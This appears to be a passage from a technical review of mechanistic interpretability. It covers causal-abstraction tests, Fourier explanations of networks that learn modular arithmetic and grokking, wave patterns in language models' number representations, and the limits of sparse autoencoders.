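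The theorem has further assumptions, most of them mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. For every possible output, each layer must have some activation that leads to that output. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Under these conditions, the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Because no two inputs share an activation, the map can in effect identify the input from its activation and calculate any of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can select an activation that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. The network therefore doesn't need to contain anything that resembles the algorithm's intermediate steps.

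Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on the indirect-object task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had a single internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a flexible enough map, IIA reached 100% in models of every size with random weights, so IIA with such a map fails the random-network test. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since a random model can't do the task.

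With linear maps, by contrast, IIA in the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. A rotation can change which coordinates researchers swap, but it can't carry out a new calculation on them, so it can do little to recover a variable that the network hasn't already made available in a usable form.

A linear map will miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Researchers who study probes face the same trade-off, since a probe can be too simple to find the information or powerful enough to supply it itself. Restricting the map to be linear doesn't fully prevent the second problem, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

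Testing a map on new inputs helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. It had learned to handle particular names rather than the structure of the sentence. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on unseen inputs.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can check methods more directly on networks whose algorithm they chose. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns interchange interventions into a training objective, so that a network learns to respond to swaps as a given algorithm would. Researchers can also write an algorithm in the programming language RASP and convert it into a transformer's weights.

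In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 varied networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them.

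The method compares two models without describing what either one does. It makes altered copies of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour, then tests whether a copy's activations resemble those of its own original more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if the copies resemble both models equally and 0 if they always resemble their own original more. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with the counting networks.

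On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This is consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The result is weaker evidence than that from the 600 transformers, because the families also differ in training and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. The method also relies on earlier circuit studies to decide which components can safely be altered. Recognizing that two networks share an algorithm is also easier than recovering the algorithm from one of them.

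### Pearl's ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace many of these problems to a mismatch between claims and evidence. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
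|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

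By this standard, if removing a circuit changes the behaviour, that supports a claim about that removal on the tested prompts, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour could arise only in that circuit. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity they want to know, which interventions would measure it, and which other explanations would give the same results.

The causal ladder fits neural networks a little awkwardly. In medicine, the counterfactual for a single patient is the hardest thing to learn, because nobody can treat the same patient twice. In a network, researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see how the output differs. It is harder to know which change in the activations corresponds to a change in a human concept. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which a method has no basis for separating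 if they always change together in the available data. The method can recover only their combination, however precisely researchers can control the network.

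## Fourier analysis of learned arithmetic, from 2022

An intervention on a network is easiest to interpret when researchers know which variables to look for. Fourier analysis, which engineers use to split sounds and radio signals into waves, supplies good candidates for arithmetic that wraps around, such as adding hours on a clock. In small networks trained on this kind of arithmetic, it led to one of the most complete explanations of a trained network so far. Similar waves appear in language models' representations of numbers, but they are much weaker evidence of a calculation there.

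### Adding numbers by adding angles

Suppose f(n) gives a value for each of the N positions on a cycle, numbered from 0 to N − 1. The Fourier transform rewrites f as a sum of waves that each oscillate a whole number of times, k, per lap:

F_k = sum over n of f(n) e^(−2πikn/N).

F_k is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave with frequency k, and its angle gives the wave's phase, or starting point. On a cycle of four positions, for example, the values 3, 1, 1, 1 equal

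1.5 + cos(90° × n) + 0.5 cos(180° × n).

Every function on a cycle can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves is informative only when a few of them account for almost all of the function's variation.

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has modulus 12 and each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose the answer to a + b, a network can give every candidate c the score

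cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

For 9 + 5, the correct answer of 2 scores 1. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

A network can store each number's angle as a cosine and a sine, then combine two angles x and y with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

### The algorithm in a small transformer

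*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found these identities in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units. The model learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

They first applied the Fourier transform to the vectors that represent the 113 numbers. In an untrained network these vectors are random, so all 56 possible frequencies have about the same strength. After training, only six were strong, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong ones 0.998, leaving very little margin for error. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

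The weights that turn the 512 units' activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues then measured what the units supply along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 14, where w is 14 turns divided by 113, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, the identities explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

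These patterns could still have been by-products of some other calculation, so Nanda and colleagues changed the network and measured its loss on the task:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the units' activations | 5.27 |

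Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so removing the ten directions leaves the network worse than guessing. Removing the other frequencies improves it, which suggests that they contribute only noise. The account is less complete for single units, since only 433 of the 512 closely followed a simple formula with one frequency. Replacing the activations of those 433 with the formula raised the loss by just 3%.

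### Progress before the jump in accuracy

The network also showed *grokking*, which Power and colleagues had described in 2022. It fitted its training examples early on but did badly on new pairs for about 10,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose to almost 100%.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network, and they defined two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the waves for a + b at the key frequencies remain in the scores. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. If the network has only memorized those examples, removing a few frequencies should raise the loss very little.

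For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the general method. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only during the next few thousand passes, as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed the rest of the memorized solution. Without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity, the networks did not grok.

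*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, but notes that they usually have to analyse the finished network first. Nanda and colleagues could not have calculated restricted loss during training, because they did not yet know which five frequencies to keep. They also could not predict when the jump would come. Varma and colleagues later treated memorizing and generalizing as competing solutions that differ in efficiency, and correctly predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize or acquire only part of it.

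### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in architecture could lead to what looked like a different algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. They called the method of adding angles the "clock". Networks with constant attention instead used the "pizza" method, averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle and working from the midpoint.

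On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, or 2 o'clock. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, exactly opposite, and doubling that also gives 2 o'clock. Midpoints for the same answer thus lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers cut the disc into slices. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the pizza gives each candidate the score

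|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it is missing from the clock's score:

| Sum | Midpoint's distance from centre | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints for 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are all at the centre, although the answers differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

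"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguishes the two methods by *distance irrelevance*, which is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends only on a − b and close to 1 if a − b hardly matters. Its example pizza network had a distance irrelevance of 0.17, and its example clock network 0.85. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores. The clock formula still explained 75% of the same variance, so a good fit doesn't identify an algorithm.

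Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Attempts to unify the two

The difference between clock and pizza is smaller inside the network than the formulas suggest. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined what enters each unit before its activation function. In both kinds of network, it was roughly

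cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

where φ is the unit's phase. This is a sum of positions, as in the pizza. They also downloaded an original clock and an original pizza network and found that the inputs to the units formed a filled disc in each. They concluded that the clock doesn't arise naturally.

A sum like this can still lead to multiplication. If a unit squares its input, its output is

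2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)),

which contains the wave for a + b. Its phase is now 2φ, so the weights leading to the scores should have that phase too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found this doubling in trained networks with 512 ReLU units and modulus 23. The phases within each frequency were also spread evenly around the circle, so unwanted terms from different units cancelled out. With squaring units and all frequencies equally strong, what remains is a peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 9 + 5 on the clock, those would be at 6 and 10.

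He et al. also explained where the frequencies come from. Every unit starts with a weak random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency with the best combination of strength and phase grows fastest until it dominates. This fits *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), where four networks trained with modulus 113 from different random weights ended up with four different sets of three or four key frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also predicts from theory that Fourier features emerge in a two-layer network with squaring units.

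McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a more general description based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Many whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, units with one frequency respond to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. This also works for prime moduli such as 59 and 113, where the theorem itself can't split up the problem.

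This description is so general that it could fit almost any successful network that uses waves, so its predictions matter more than its fit. McCracken and colleagues proved that randomly chosen frequencies would separate the right answer well from the wrong ones even if the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies that networks learned did grow this way, except in one-layer networks that received each number as a separate input instead of a learned vector. Those networks used every frequency. McCracken and colleagues could not explain why the other networks use so few.

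The claim that the clock never arises is probably too strong. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in networks trained with several learning rules, which makes them even more clock-like than the original example. Adding pizza terms to the clock formula barely improved its fit to these networks but greatly improved its fit to artificial pizza data. Both results can be true, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described the inputs to the first layer's units, whereas distance irrelevance describes the final scores. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on whether "algorithm" refers to those inputs or to the scores.

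### The dispute over group composition

The hours on a clock form a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A *representation* replaces each operation with a matrix so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining operations. For a clock, these matrices are rotations, which is why Fourier analysis works there.

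Two teams gave different explanations of the same networks, which were trained to combine operations such as rearrangements of objects. *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai and colleagues, argued that the networks represent the two inputs as matrices, multiply them and compare the product with each possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, argued that units detect *cosets*, which are sets of related operations, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to the third place.

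Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had made true observations about single units but had not explained how the units work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned. A unit built from one of these vectors responds identically to all operations that move the vector to the same place, so it both follows a representation and detects cosets.

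This account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation of the 120 rearrangements much more often than another of the same dimension. The first representation needs a set of at least five vectors, and the second needs at least ten. The network needs a unit for every pair of vectors, so the first takes at least 25 units and the second at least 100.

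Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make a faster check possible. They trained 100 networks on the 120 rearrangements. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third as long as trying every input. It gave no guarantee for most of the others, often because the network visibly departed from the explanation. The program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, although a better translation of that explanation into a proof might have.

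Interventions had been less decisive. Stander and colleagues had used several to support the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that they knew the account could not describe. The interventions could have refuted the account, but their results supported it only weakly.

### Circles without a calculation

Modular addition requires numbers to wrap around, which can lead a network to represent them in a circle. Circles can also appear because of how often items occur together in the data, even if the network never adds them.

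Suppose texts mention neighbouring seasons together more often than opposite ones, and that this depends only on how far apart the seasons are. Let the similarity be 3 between a season and itself, 1 between neighbours and 0 between opposites. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Summer** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
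| **Autumn** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Winter** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying this table by the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (3, 0, −3, 0), which is the same wave tripled. The shifted wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also triples, while the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) stays the same size. Apart from a constant, the two slow waves are therefore the table's leading components. A method that uses these two waves as coordinates places spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons form a ring in the right order, even though nobody has calculated anything about them.

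The same happens on any cycle where similarity depends only on distance. Shifting every item by one place leaves the table of similarities unchanged, and waves are the patterns that keep their form under such shifts. The cosine curves from random walks have a similar origin. In 2026, Karkada and colleagues used this symmetry to explain curved arrangements of months, years and places in language models. They also found such arrangements in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it.

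### Numbers in language models

Language models also represent numbers with waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows that wave-based probes can decode numbers in ordinary text from the activations of six models. If a model also stores a number's size along a straight line, the line and a circle together form the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described in 2025.

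In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked how much such waves reveal about what a model has learned. They applied the Fourier transform to the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, from old word vectors to DeepSeek-V3. The same periods appeared when they just counted how often each number occurs in text.

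A model can have a strong wave with period 10 even when a linear probe can't recover each number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same text and scored linear probes for the last digit from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). The probes scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on an LSTM, even though the LSTM's wave was stronger.

Values assigned to numbers can contain a wave with period 2 even when no single threshold separates the even numbers from the odd ones. In a toy example, the numbers 0 to 5 have the values 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The values for the even numbers add up to 30 and those for the odd numbers to 33, and this difference of 3 produces the wave. But no threshold separates 0, 10 and 20 from 1, 11 and 21. With the values 0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.2, the difference is still 3 and the wave is equally strong, but a threshold of 0.5 separates the two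 groups. The strength of the wave depends on the average of each group, while a probe's accuracy also depends on the spread within each group.

To find out where the two properties come from, Fu and colleagues altered the training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number appears overall, the waves remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the waves. When they moved sequences of numbers from one text to another, which separated the numbers from the words that normally surround them, the transformer's score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. Allowing only one number in each stretch of text lowered the score from 85 to 45. So the model learns last digits partly from the surrounding words and partly from other numbers nearby.

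Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. Numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, so the models had to add modulo 1,000. For example, the last token of the answer to 700 + 600 is 300. These models learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around, and the waves varied with the random starting weights and the training algorithm. The periods also changed with the number system, and models trained in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

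Fu and colleagues include Nanda's work among studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier patterns, and warn that the patterns alone are not enough evidence. But Nanda and colleagues also showed that removing the waves destroyed the network's ability to add. In a language model, being able to read the last digit from the activations doesn't show that the model adds by rotating angles. It could use many narrow heuristics instead. For example, one unit might favour answers between 150 and 180, and another might favour answers ending in 4. The second unit's response repeats every ten numbers, so it would also produce a wave with period 10. To help distinguish the two methods, researchers could move a number a short way around one of its circles and check whether the answer changes by the corresponding amount.

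Fu and colleagues cite earlier studies that traced periodic features into the parts of language models that carry out addition. Their own evidence that models use these features is indirect. When they trained their models further on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the model first trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. Remainders readable from the model's number representations may have helped, but ordinary text also teaches a model other things about numbers, such as which ones are larger.

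## Sparse coding of activations, from 2023

Fourier analysis uses a fixed list of waves, which helps when a network has learned arithmetic on a cycle. Nobody knows what the list should contain for most of what a language model represents. Sparse coding learns the list from the data, assuming that a system can represent a huge number of things but represents only a few of them at any moment.

### From the visual cortex to language models

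In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to explain cells in the first visual area of the cortex, many of which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. They rebuilt small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few patterns, which were learned through training. The learned patterns looked much like the edges the cells respond to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, count this among the foundational observations of computational neuroscience. Physiologists had measured the cells decades earlier, so the theory could be checked against independent measurements, but nobody has such measurements for the features in a language model.

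Applied to a network, sparse coding describes a vector of activations x as

x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m,

where each f is a direction of length 1 that stands for a feature, and each a is that feature's strength. On any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. The number of features, m, can be far larger than the number of dimensions.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed the *superposition hypothesis*, that networks store more features than they have dimensions. This would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things, since each unit would contribute to many feature directions.

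Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. If only the feature pointing right is on, with strength 1, then x = (1, 0). The dot products of x with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, which leaves the correct strengths. If two features are on, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so a later layer could recover which two are on, but at half their true strength. If all three are on equally, they cancel out and x is zero. Superposition therefore works only when features are rarely on together.

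### Training a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the input passes through a layer that is much wider than the input but has few active units. Researchers call these units latents, to distinguish them from the units of the network under study. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of small open language models. For activations x, an SAE computes

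z = ReLU(W x + b),
x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m.

The encoder, W and b, decides which latents are active. The decoder directions d are the dictionary, which should match the true features f. Training minimizes

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m),

so the SAE has to reconstruct x accurately while keeping the latents' total activity low.

Researchers run text through the language model with its weights frozen and record the activations at one layer. The SAE encodes and decodes these activations, and gradient descent adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce the loss. Each direction must keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents' values, without making the latents any sparser.

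The penalty also makes latents understate the strength of features. If x contains one feature of strength a, and a latent's direction matches it exactly, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0. Several later designs limit the number of active latents instead. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

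To test whether their latents were interpretable, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each latent from texts that activated it, then predict its activity on other texts from the description alone. The latents scored higher than units, random directions or principal components, though the advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the final layer. One latent responded to certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". On the indirect-object task, they needed to patch fewer latents than principal components to move the model's predictions towards a different name.

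Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published similar results for a one-layer transformer in the same year. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists DNA sequences and legal terms among the features from this early work. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and other teams trained them on GPT-4 and Gemma 2.

### What compressed sensing guarantees

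Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. This is possible if most of the unknowns are zero. Suppose we know all the directions, and x is an exact sum of s of them. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, meaning the absolute value of their dot product. A standard theorem guarantees that no other combination of s or fewer directions gives the same x if

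s < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To prove this, suppose two different combinations gave the same x. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero. The other directions in it must cancel out the one with the largest coefficient, but each overlaps with that one by at most μ, so at least 1/μ of them are needed. A combination that adds up to zero therefore needs at least 1 + 1/μ directions, which is more than 2s.

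In the plane with three features, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem covers only one active feature. Two can indeed be ambiguous, because two features at strength 1 give the same x as the remaining feature at strength −1. (An SAE would avoid this particular mistake, since its latents cannot be negative.)

Korznikov and colleagues ran a test with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. However carefully someone arranges that many directions, μ is at least

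√((3200 − 100) / (100 × 3199)) ≈ 0.098.

The limit is then about 5.6, so the theorem covers at most five active features, but the test had 20 on average. Korznikov and colleagues also drew their directions at random, which makes the largest overlap about 0.5, so the theorem covers only one active feature.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a combination that adds up to zero needs at least 101 of them. Two different combinations of up to 50 directions each therefore can't give the same x. For someone who knew all 3,200 directions and the exact activations, there would be only one such combination, but finding it could take an enormous search.

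An SAE also has to learn the directions, which the theorem doesn't cover. Korznikov and colleagues point out that learning a dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and that the answer may not be unique unless strong conditions hold. Cunningham and colleagues cite theory and simulations in which the sparsity penalty does recover the true directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's weak theoretical foundations among the field's unsolved problems.

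The loss can even be lower for the wrong directions. Suppose one feature marks words that begin with L, and another, at right angles to it, marks the word "lion". Both are on at strength 1 whenever "lion" appears, so a correct dictionary incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them reproduces the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by using the merged latent for "lion" and leaving the general latent off. Someone who used the general latent to find words that begin with L would then miss "lion". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) discusses earlier work that found such gaps in real dictionaries, an effect known as feature absorption.

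### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested what SAEs recover by generating artificial activations from their 3,200 directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data exactly. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, even though this setting was far outside the range of the theorem. In the same test, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

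Explaining 67% of the variance is less impressive than it sounds. In 100 dimensions, one random direction accounts for about 1% of a vector's squared length on average, but the best of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12%. Choosing the best direction for the remainder 20 times would leave about 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the squared length. An SAE can't search like this because it chooses its latents in a single step, but a large dictionary can clearly reconstruct a lot without containing any of the true features.

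In the more realistic version, some features were common and others appeared as rarely as once in 300,000 samples. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activity. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing nearly every rare feature, which is a serious limitation when the feature of interest is rare.

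Real features are correlated, unlike those in this test. On a benchmark with more realistic correlations, TopK again recovered features best. But Korznikov and colleagues found no sign of this advantage in their tests on a real language model.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that kept some components at or near their random starting values. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only each latent's threshold and decoder direction. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

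They trained these on 500 million tokens, using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. When a language model described the latents and tested the descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 and the ordinary one 0.90, in a single run. They also measured how well one latent could detect a concept, where guessing would score 0.5, and how well latents could edit one attribute of a subject without disturbing others. An example of such an edit is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. For BatchTopK, the averages over three runs were:

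| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match ordinary SAEs is too strong. No baseline matches them on all three measures, and the headline figures (0.69 for detection and 0.73 for editing) come from different baselines. In 30 comparisons across two models, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, detected concepts significantly better 21 times and edited attributes significantly better 20 times. Still, the gaps are often small, and a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

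The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random, because its constraint leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

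These baselines all used a trained language model, so the activations were meaningful even when the latents were random. A random direction picks out texts whose activations point that way, and those texts may well have something in common. About 30% of the latents with random encoders scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap and colleagues instead applied the random-network null, training ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, randomized in several ways. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and was scored on how well it could use the descriptions to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

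In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested. A control model that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. This suggests that information about each word survives the random layers, as it did with the probes on untrained BERT, so an SAE can find latents for single words, which are easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, and this did not change with depth. Training therefore changes the latents in a way that the standard interpretability score does not detect.

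The scores can separate trained models from random ones in some settings. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single token.

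### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found the features a model uses, training it again from different random weights should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

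By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

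Latents without a match could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was accurate, but the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. Each dictionary therefore seems to be one of many useful ways to divide up the activations. The features are not identifiable from reconstruction and sparsity alone, in the sense used in the opening section.

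Stability would not prove that the features are real, either, because a procedure can consistently reach the same wrong answer. SAEs with ReLU units and the original penalty were more stable than TopK, and earlier studies found that GPT-2 dictionaries of this kind shared more than 90% of their latents. Yet TopK was the design that recovered the true features in the artificial test.

SAEs can also agree because they were initialized with the same random seed. One study reported good results matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection it used started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting points early in training, so some of the matches may come from the shared initial weights.

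### Finding a concept you already know

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mainly trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this in hindsight as a tactical mistake, because nobody knew what a lower reconstruction error would make possible. The team learned more from tasks with a clear measure of success.

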